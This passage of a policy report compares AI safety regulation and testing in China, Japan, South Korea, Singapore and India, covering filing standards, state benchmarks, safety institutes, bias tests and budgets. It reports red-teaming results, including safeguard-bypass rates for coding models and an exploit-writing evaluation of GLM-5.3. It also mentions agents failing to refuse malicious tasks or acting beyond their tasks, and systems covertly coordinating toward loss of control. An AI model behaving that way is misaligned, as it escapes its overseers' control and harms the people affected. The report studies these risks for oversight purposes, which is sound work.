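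Adding biology questions would not fully solve this, because the test examines only a model's answers. It doesn't check whether a model given tools and a target can break into a server. The drafters probably didn't leave this out through ignorance, since Fudan University is listed among them and its researchers had reported their self-replication experiment four months before China issued the standard.

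### Regulating a service or a model

Chinese regulation concentrates on models offered to the public through an interface such as a website, though the same model may also be used inside a company or released for anyone to download. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and the standard defines a service provider as someone who offers AI through an interface.

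There is a good case for this, because a model's risks depend on how people use it, and a chatbot for children needs different protections from a tool for chemists. A service also has an operator, whom the regulator can order to fix a problem or shut down. Researchers can still train and study models without asking permission. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, makes the economic argument in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. She writes that since 2023 China's leaders have told regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 appeared under this regime, which is decent evidence that the rules did not stop Chinese companies from competing, though not evidence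 of whether the models are safe.

The objection is that many of the standard's protections are outside the model, so they don't apply to downloaded weights. These protections include keyword filters, staff who monitor the output, and suspensions for users who keep entering illegal content. The standard does have rules for models that run on a user's own device, but they assume that the provider still controls the software. The provider must install a security module, update its keywords whenever the device is online, and send out patches. It can't do this when someone runs downloaded weights with software it doesn't control. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of these models as exposing the limits of any safeguard that depends on the developer.

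The 90% test applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter changes them, which slightly weakens the objection. A developer therefore has to train some safety into the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that training too. However, further training can remove it, and it covers only the 31 listed risks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

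Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models, track their spread or detect backdoors in foreign ones. According to AI Safety in China, they want a permanent assessment centre and three tiers of control based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could change that quickly.

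Others would go further and regulate development. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend work on a model that poses extreme risks. That would require new legislation. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but by late 2025 the legislature no longer seemed to treat a comprehensive law as urgent, according to AI Safety in China.

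Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the standard, has explained that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave). For now, the system relies largely on researchers to behave ethically and tell the government promptly about problems, according to a summary of an interview with Zhang in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

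### The state-linked testers

The industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs tests closer to those of a safety institute. When it launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024, the topics included whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The results it published in 2025 covered a narrower range of topics. One set dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

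The other set covered 15 open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

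These results are worrying, and the filing test would not have produced them. But they are of limited use to anyone choosing a model, because CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. A programmer who wants to avoid the two high-risk models generally can't find out which they are.

CAICT widened its benchmark again in February 2026 with version 2.0, which adds deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, and agent safety. The additions are still mostly a plan, since the test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of them. In its first results of the year, agents that run on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is a good reason to test agents' actions as well as their text.

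For the main 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, scheduled tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The tests cover the safety of coding models and AI smartphones, and how much of a coding job AI can do by itself. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building another benchmark in July 2026, for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

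CAICT explained in a November 2025 report that it prioritizes risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control is a medium to low priority because it would be very severe but is unlikely soon. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget if the estimates of likelihood are right, but those estimates could become outdated quickly, and tests for loss of control take time to develop. The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance.

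Standards committee TC260, which drew up GB/T 45654, covers a broader range of risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 and 2025 versions discuss AI's potential role in cyberattacks and in biological and other weapons, as well as loss of control over AI. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The framework is guidance, which the committee still has to turn into standards that companies can follow. In January 2025, the committee listed the standards it planned to write to implement the 2024 version, but by April 2026 it had not updated the list to match the 2025 version.

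The working group that TC260 set up in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, may speed this up. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. TC260's priorities for the year include agents, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people. The list does not name biological weapons or loss of control, though work on agents could cover part of the latter.

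| Rules or tests | Binding? | Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes, for public services in China | Not by name, but providers must stop and report misuse |
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended, but supports compulsory filing | No category for any of them |
| TC260 governance framework | No | All three in the 2024 and 2025 versions |
| CAICT benchmark 2.0 (2026) | No, companies register | Loss of control and dangerous misuse, with only some tests scheduled in early 2026 |
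| Shanghai AI Lab risk framework | No | All three |

The binding rules therefore do the least to address the gravest risks. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst who contributed to the conference report, considers Shanghai AI Lab the closest thing China has to an engineering-focused evaluation laboratory. But he finds little public evidence that it can demand early access to companies' models, or that its findings automatically affect whether the CAC approves them. The lab also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors.

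Observers disagree about whether the priorities are changing. Triolo thinks the 2026 conference, where Xi spoke about AI safety, showed the start of a shift towards frontier risks. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended, left thinking that regulators still care mainly about controlling information. Xi's speech and CAICT's new benchmark support Triolo's view of where priorities are heading, but Graylin's description is more accurate for a company that wants to launch a chatbot today.

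### What companies publish

Test results that companies give to a regulator don't help anybody else. The best measure of how little reaches the public is SemiAnalysis's count of models released from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Of 857 models, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models, according to China Economic Review. The remaining 13 had some safety information but no result that clearly belonged to the model.

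The count includes only published tests, so it misses any private ones. Many of the 813 models must have gone through some testing, because any that powered a public chatbot in China after August 2023 needed a safety assessment. We can't tell whether the companies also tested for dangerous abilities. The percentage also depends on which models are included. Minor releases count as much as flagships, and the period begins in 2021, before chatbots had made safety reports common anywhere.

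The nearest figures for Western developers measure different things. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 leading AI agents, mainly from the United States and China. Developers published a safety document specific to the agent for only four of them (13%). We'd expect more disclosure for a small set of prominent products like these than across every release since 2021.

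Leading Western companies seem more likely than leading Chinese ones to report testing their models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. The other four were Meta, xAI and the two Chinese companies in the index, Zhipu and DeepSeek. With only seven companies, a change of practice at one would alter the comparison.

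The Western record is not especially good either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) concluded that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the trend since then has not been encouraging.

### Compliance or chips?

Chinese companies may publish so little because they treat safety as a matter of compliance. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin repeatedly heard that developers follow the government's rules, already find them burdensome, and rarely treat safety as a research priority of their own. Such a company runs the tests that the regulator wants and hands over the results, but it has little reason to test for anything else or to show the public what it found.

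The other explanation is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Several people told Graylin that developers with too little computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would allow them more if it really cared about safety. China does have a shortage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Engineers also have to adapt models to Chinese chips, which takes time they could spend on tests. A test run with little computing power can miss a dangerous ability, as the UK AISI warned about cyber risks.

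There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. The people who make it want the restrictions lifted, and the restrictions don't fully work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced chips, through partners abroad.

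A chip shortage could explain why a company skips long, compute-heavy tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but not why companies don't publish the results of smaller tests. Putting a few thousand questions to a model takes very little computing power compared with serving millions of users, and publishing the score takes almost none. The compliance explanation accounts for both the missing tests and the missing results. A chip shortage probably makes things worse, since a company short of computing power will first cut the tests that no regulator requires.

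## What can the institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore do?

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have an AI safety institute in the Network, and China does not. Unlike China's regulator, though, none of the three institutes can keep a chatbot off the market. All three opened in 2024 inside existing organisations: a government technology agency in Japan, a state research laboratory in South Korea and a university in Singapore. Japan's institute has the fullest public record, so it gives the best idea of what a small institute can do.

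### Japan: about 30 people and 12 ministries

The Japanese institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024, less than two months after the prime minister announced it, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which comes under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies help to direct it, along with five technical organisations, including the IPA. Its part-time director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to an overview by J-AISI (2026).

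In March 2026 J-AISI had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares this with about 60 people at the US centre and about 200 at the UK AISI. The report does not give a budget, but it describes several problems. AI specialists are scarce, and civil service rules limit what the institute can offer them. The institute is also a "virtual organization" whose partners have different rules for handling information, and its layers of governance make it slow to respond. Both could be a serious handicap if a developer offered an unreleased model for a week on condition of secrecy.

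The staff figure understates Japan's capacity because the partner organisations do much of the technical research. AISI Japan's (2025) list of their projects includes automated red-teaming over several turns of conversation at the National Institute of Informatics and work on adversarial attacks at RIKEN, the national research institute.

Most of J-AISI's own output is guidance for companies that build or sell AI products. One guide sets out what to evaluate, including safety, fairness, privacy and security. Another explains how to red-team a product by working out what could go wrong, planning attacks that could cause it, carrying them out and reporting the results. Its 2025 edition applies this procedure to a system that looks up documents before it answers, and includes the resulting reports. The institute updates its guidance, and the evaluation guide reached version 1.20 in July 2026,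 according to IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026).

Companies found it hard to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released free software and test questions. It is now working with companies and researchers on JAI-Trust, a set of Japanese benchmarks in eight groups that cover bias, harm from conversations with AI, false information, risks in particular fields, attempts to bypass safeguards, data leaks, agents and security. A hospital or bank could use this work to check a product, but most of it would not show whether a new frontier model can do something dangerous.

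Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, gives the country's AI safety institute, J-AISI, little power over developers. The Act sets no fines, and J-AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. Article 16 lets the government investigate harms from AI and advise companies, and J-AISI expects to give technical support to these investigations, for instance those into deepfakes and copyright.

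The Japanese government wants a stronger institute. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted under the Act in December 2025, calls for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately and for technical evaluations of AI models. That would give it about 60 people, the same as J-AISI's estimate for the US centre. Six months later the government drafted a revision of the plan that promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, partly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In October 2026 an expert panel moved to set up a working group that will discuss amending the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

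### A test that first gave the wrong answer

J-AISI's most informative published test measured how well Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits its code to a grading tool, which runs it and checks what it achieves. A submission that lets an attacker run any code they like scores the maximum of 16 points.

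GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 scored by the previous version, GLM-5.2. This was suspicious, because others had reported that the new model was better at such attacks. When the testers read the logs, they found that GLM-5.3 had not called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working exploits without submitting them.

The likely culprit was the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. The testers changed three settings, which concerned whether the model was explicitly in reasoning mode and whether its earlier reasoning stayed available to it in later steps. They then ran both GLM models again. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results:

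| Model | First score (out of 16) | Score after the changes | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | not retested | 1 |

The same changes raised GLM-5.2's score by a fifth and GLM-5.3's nearly fourteenfold, so a harness that works acceptably for one model can fail almost completely on its successor. Because the testers changed all three settings together, they could not tell which mattered most.

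The corrected score is credible because it is close to the scores others reported. Zhipu reported about 8.7 and the US centre about 9.8, though the US centre gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is weaker because Opus did not get the new settings and might have scored higher with them.

The test is also limited in what it can show about real attacks. It ran V8 alone, without the protections that surround it in a browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. The test also did not examine whether the model could find new flaws. Still, the grader ran the code, so the model produced working exploits. In seven of the eight tasks at the highest level, it could run code of its choice.

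Running all 41 tasks on GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. The testers didn't need Zhipu's permission, since the model was public. But they did need the skill to distrust a reassuring result, and an earlier model and other people's reports to compare it with. An institute without these might have announced that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless.

The test came rather late, however. CAISI (2026), the US centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. J-AISI published its results for the same model on 2 October and concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been public since August, and CAISI had published its assessment of that model on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). J-AISI's conclusion was therefore out of date when it appeared, and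 J-AISI corrected it on 30 October, six weeks after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3.

The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap in a way that is less likely to mislead. It found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so readers can see that the reassurance will last only months.

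### South Korea: a law with a high threshold

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, and planned to employ about 30 people. Its budget and current headcount are unclear, and it has made less of its testing public than Japan's institute has. But South Korea has the strongest AI law of the three countries.

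South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and places safety duties on developers of very large models. Article 32 requires these developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The Act's implementing decree applies these duties to models that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training and meet further conditions.

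That is a very high threshold. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a tenth of the threshold, so the duties probably don't apply to most Korean models and apply mainly to the largest foreign ones, if any. This is partly reasonable, because the largest models are generally the most capable and their developers can best afford the work. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A smaller model with good training data could be better at cyberattacks than a larger one, and its developer would have no duties under Article 32.

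The ministry can demand documents and investigate if it suspects a breach, and can order a developer to fix it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer, and it applies to ignoring an order rather than to neglecting the safety duties themselves. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the system will remain largely untested until 2027.

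The Act therefore gives the Korean government a right to developers' safety paperwork, but does not give the institute a general right to examine a model before release. A ministry that has a developer's risk assessment could still ask the institute to check the weakest parts of that assessment.

### Naver's promise to test every three months

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine and develops its own language models, published a frontier safety framework in June 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with such policies, and Naver is the only one from Japan, South Korea or Singapore. Samsung signed the same commitments as Naver at the Seoul summit but is not on the list.

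Naver's framework covers two dangers: loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance appears to have grown sixfold, using computing power as an indicator. To guard against misuse, it restricts who can use a system, or withholds it, depending on the system's purpose and the protections it needs.

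A fixed schedule helps because a company can't postpone a test indefinitely by arguing that a model isn't new enough to need one. The sixfold rule is less useful. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high at writing exploits. A similar jump at Naver might not trigger an early test if it came from better training methods rather than more computing power.

METR's comparison shows larger gaps in the framework. It sets conditions for halting a release, but no capability thresholds for judging when a model has become too dangerous. It also lacks commitments to bring out a model's full ability in tests, protect its parameters from theft, or halt development. Given the Japanese test, the missing commitment on full ability matters most. Naver could run its promised quarterly evaluations and still underestimate a model's ability each time, as the 0.61 result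 did in that test.

### Bias that an English test would miss

Some of South Korea's most useful safety research comes from outside the institute. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), from Naver and the university KAIST, built *KoBBQ*, a test of social bias in Korean that builds on an American test, BBQ. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which one did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. A fair model answers that it can't know, while a biased one picks the person who fits a stereotype. Other versions include the missing information, to check whether a stereotype makes the model ignore the facts.

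Stereotypes differ between countries, so the researchers did more than translate the questions. They kept those that made sense in South Korea, replaced the target group in others, and dropped those with no Korean equivalent. They then wrote questions for four new categories: region of origin within the country, educational background, family structure and political orientation. They used a large survey of Koreans to check that people recognised the stereotypes.

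*KoBBQ* compared several language models' results on its own questions and on a machine-translated version of BBQ, and found clear differences in the measured bias. This is good evidence that a translated test can give misleading results, since the models and the language were the same in both cases. The test is less impressive than its size suggests, because its 76,048 questions come from 268 templates and many differ only in the names of people or groups. The scores are for models from around 2023 and have aged more than the method, which testers in other countries could reuse for their own local stereotypes.

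### Singapore: a university institute and a market for tests

Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre already existed, with S$50 million in public funding announced in 2022 for research on trustworthy technology. That figure is a rough guide to the institute's resources, because the money also covered research outside AI safety. The institute's current staff numbers are unclear.

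Singapore's institute has no power to demand a model from a developer. The country has no general AI law, and relies on voluntary frameworks and on regulators for sectors such as finance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for digital industries, does much of the work that other countries give to their institutes. It started AI Verify, a free toolkit for checking properties such as fairness and robustness, and Project Moonshot, which lets developers run benchmarks and red-teaming on language models. It also organises a red-teaming challenge with other Asian countries, and Japan's institute (J-AISI) brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round.

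IMDA also wants companies to buy tests from independent specialists. In a 2025 pilot, 17 organisations that used AI worked with 16 testing firms to check real products. One Singaporean tester, AIDX, has about 10,000 test cases on topics such as threatening content, cultural bias and privacy, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. A customer chooses a model, and the platform scores each answer from 1 to 5, with low marks for dangerous content and high marks for suitable refusals. Its founder, Yifan Jia, argues that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. For example, a bank's chatbot could reveal customer data because of how the bank connected the model to its records, even if the model passed every test.

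Private testers in a market like this can check far more products than a small public institute can, and they don't depend on the government's budget. But the customer usually pays the tester, and may prefer one who finds little. Public test methods reduce this problem, since a tester who uses them can't quietly choose easier questions. Private testers work mostly on finished products, so they don't replace tests of whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

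The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a non-profit that supports researchers rather than developing tests. It provides a shared workspace and runs events and training, which give newcomers a way into the field without a university post.

Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. A filter trained on American text may miss an insult in Singlish. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the government's technology agency, built *RabakBench* to measure how often filters miss such content.

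The researchers collected real Singlish comments from the internet and used language models to generate more examples that might get past a filter. They checked which models agreed best with human judges, then had several models label each example by majority vote. They then translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, trying to preserve the tone and the level of offence. When they ran 11 widely used filters on the resulting set of more than 5,000 examples, many did much worse than their reputation would suggest.

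The result should worry any company that relies on an imported filter in Singapore. The labels are the weakest part of the test, because the models that supplied them may miss some of the same harmful content as the filters. If so, the filters perform even worse than the test shows. The test data in three of the four languages also includes translations from Singlish, so it may lack insults that only a Tamil speaker would think of. The test covers harmful content such as hateful, sexual and violent material, but not whether a model can give expert help with a weapon.

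### What the developers have promised

None of the three governments can require developers to provide early access to a frontier model, so they have signed agreements with American companies. As publicly described, these agreements offer much less than the headlines suggest.

J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. Its annual report describes the first as cooperation for "a trusted AI ecosystem" and does not mention unreleased models. The report, written five months after that signing, also says that the British and American institutes evaluate models with companies and that Japan "needs to explore cooperation" of this kind, so the Anthropic memorandum had apparently not yet led to any joint evaluation. J-AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for its October 2026 study, but it may have used the public versions.

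South Korea's institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. The two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information so that tests reflect the Korean language and society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). They left the details to a later meeting, and the science ministry's announcement did not mention access to models. The agreement also gives OpenAI expert advice about a large market.

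Singapore comes closest to discussing access. In a memorandum of 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop ways of testing models, including how safely they work in different languages. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that they will "explore ways to access" frontier models, which is a weak commitment. Microsoft is also an odd partner, since the most capable models come from other companies. IMDA's answer was that Microsoft has its own models and also offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. But cloud customers get those models only after release, and Microsoft would presumably need the developers' permission to share them earlier.

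None of these agreements appears to have led to a published pre-deployment test. They may have led to private briefings or tests, and the three from 2026 are only about six months old. A reasonable way to judge the agreements would be to see whether any of the institutes publishes test results for a model by its release date.

### Japan and South Korea compare methods

The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. On the first day, they described their work, including Japanese trials in healthcare and robotics. On the second day, they discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. The Japanese staff presented JAI-Trust, and the Koreans presented red-teaming for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

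The Japanese and South Korean institutes have good reason to work together. Both want tests that reflect their own languages, and the detailed example in Japan's red-teaming guide covers only text, so Korean experience with images and sound could help. But the institutes did not announce a joint project or a date for another meeting, as 春夏冬 points out. They already take part in the Network's joint tests, so the workshop mainly adds direct contact between technical staff rather than a new ability to test.

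The three countries differ most clearly in who does the testing. J-AISI ran its own test of a dangerous ability, while the Korean and Singaporean studies came from other organisations and dealt with bias and harmful language. South Korea has the most legal authority but has barely used it, and Singapore has the most developed market for private tests.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
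| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Host | IPA, a government agency | ETRI, a state research laboratory | Nanyang Technological University |
| People | About 30 (March 2026), with a plan to double | About 30 planned at launch | Unclear |
| Money | Unclear | Unclear | S$50 million for the host centre, announced in 2022 |
| Computing power | Unclear, but enough to test GLM-5.3 | Unclear | Unclear |
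| Access to models | Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, no known early access | Memorandum with OpenAI, no known early access | IMDA is exploring access with Microsoft |
| Legal authority | Can support government investigations, no fines | Ministry can demand safety documents, small fines after a grace period | None over developers |
| Research result | GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits, by the institute | Korean social bias, by KAIST and Naver | Harmful Singlish that filters miss, by government and other researchers |

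## What capacity do India and the Gulf states have?

Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3 with about 30 staff and an estimated $679 in usage fees. India and the Gulf states have far more computing power than a test like that needs, but testers are much harder to find there than chips. India offers researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying chips by the tens of thousands.

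### An institute awaiting its "formal constitution"

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme, with universities and companies as the spokes. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited partners to apply. Each would set up its own "cell" and do work the hub assigned.

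This design suits a country whose AI researchers are mostly outside the civil service, because the hub can use them without hiring them. But the hub still needs staff who can set the work and spot a bad result. A developer might also hesitate to share an unreleased model with cells at a dozen universities.

It is unclear whether the institute exists yet. The 2025 invitation described it as established, but in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that the number of safety projects would grow after the institute's "formal constitution" (*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, Business Standard, 2026). The institute's staff numbers are also unclear.

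Shrivastava counted 13 projects. The first eight covered subjects such as making a model forget data, reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms. The government chose five more in October 2025 from over 400 proposals, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*. Several of these deal with deepfakes. Anvil, a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses, is the closest to frontier testing. The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists it as the work of a company and an institute in Dharwad. The first eight projects and the later five account for Shrivastava's full count, so the programme apparently added none in the following year.

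The budget helps to explain this. A parliamentary report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), gives the mission's five-year allocations. (A crore is ten million.)

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
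| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

India's AI mission has allocated about $2.5 million to safety over five years, which is less than two weeks of the UK AISI's funding. It has set aside five times as much for overheads. Salaries are lower in India, and safety researchers can also use the subsidised chips, so the gap in real capacity is smaller than the gap in funding, though still very large.

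The mission as a whole is also spending slowly. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for it in 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

### What the guidelines and the summit added

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the IT ministry appointed, conclude that existing laws can deal with many of the risks from AI. The police, for example, can already use the Information Technology Act against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. Under the official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the safety institute would do research, draft standards, develop tests and advise regulators. The summary also tells regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.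 The institute would therefore be an adviser like Japan's, with no power to demand access to a model.

The committee did consider extreme risks, warning that advanced systems might covertly coordinate with each other and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It recommended monitoring, audit trails and human involvement in critical decisions. A hospital or a bank can apply these measures to a model it uses. They help contain a failure, but they don't reveal beforehand whether the model is likely to cause one.

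The firmest legal duty is to report cyber incidents. In September 2026, sources in India's IT ministry said companies must already do this, and that such incidents include AI agents acting beyond their tasks. The ministry was tightening the rules on when companies must report and what they must include, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). These reports could provide useful evidence, though only after something has gone wrong.

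New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. The AI Security Institute said beforehand that members of the Network planned to use the summit to compare lessons and agree on evaluation priorities. The Indian government's follow-up was mainly about using AI. After the prime minister asked ministries to find uses for it, 62 ministries and departments identified 762 problems that AI might help with, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. If even a tenth of these lead to working systems, India will have far more public AI services to check than it has safety projects.

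### Caste, language and farm advice

At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Taken literally, this is too harsh, because Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, including researchers at IIT Bombay, published *IndiBias*, a test of social bias in India, in 2024.

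As with *KoBBQ*, the researchers adapted an American test. They translated its sentence pairs into Hindi, then used language models to help collect Indian stereotypes, including ones about caste, religion and region. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical but mention different groups, and one fits a stereotype. The tester checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. For an unbiased model, that would be the stereotyped sentence in about half the pairs.

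*IndiBias* has 800 sentence pairs and 300 sets of terms for measuring bias between groups. It compared ten language models and found more bias against most groups defined by two characteristics. Testers who check caste and gender separately could therefore miss some of the worst results.

The test covers only English and Hindi, while India's constitution recognises 22 languages. It also measures which sentence a model rates as likely, which may not match what a chatbot would say to a user or how it would rank job applicants. The models tested are now old. Vatsa's complaint is fairer if it is about whether benchmarks are used, since Vatsa added that no models use benchmarks developed independently in India, and a test won't protect many people if developers ignore it.

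AI can cause local harms besides bias. The Indian government's chatbot for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra, works in 11 regional languages and answers more than 8,000 questions a day, mostly about farm payments and other schemes. The agriculture ministry plans to offer broader farming advice. It told the Standing Committee that when an AI system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser, it is unclear who is liable for the lost crop. Testing such a system properly would mean asking it realistic questions in each language and having an agronomist check the answers, which testers in London or Washington are unlikely to do for India.

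### Why India puts present harms first

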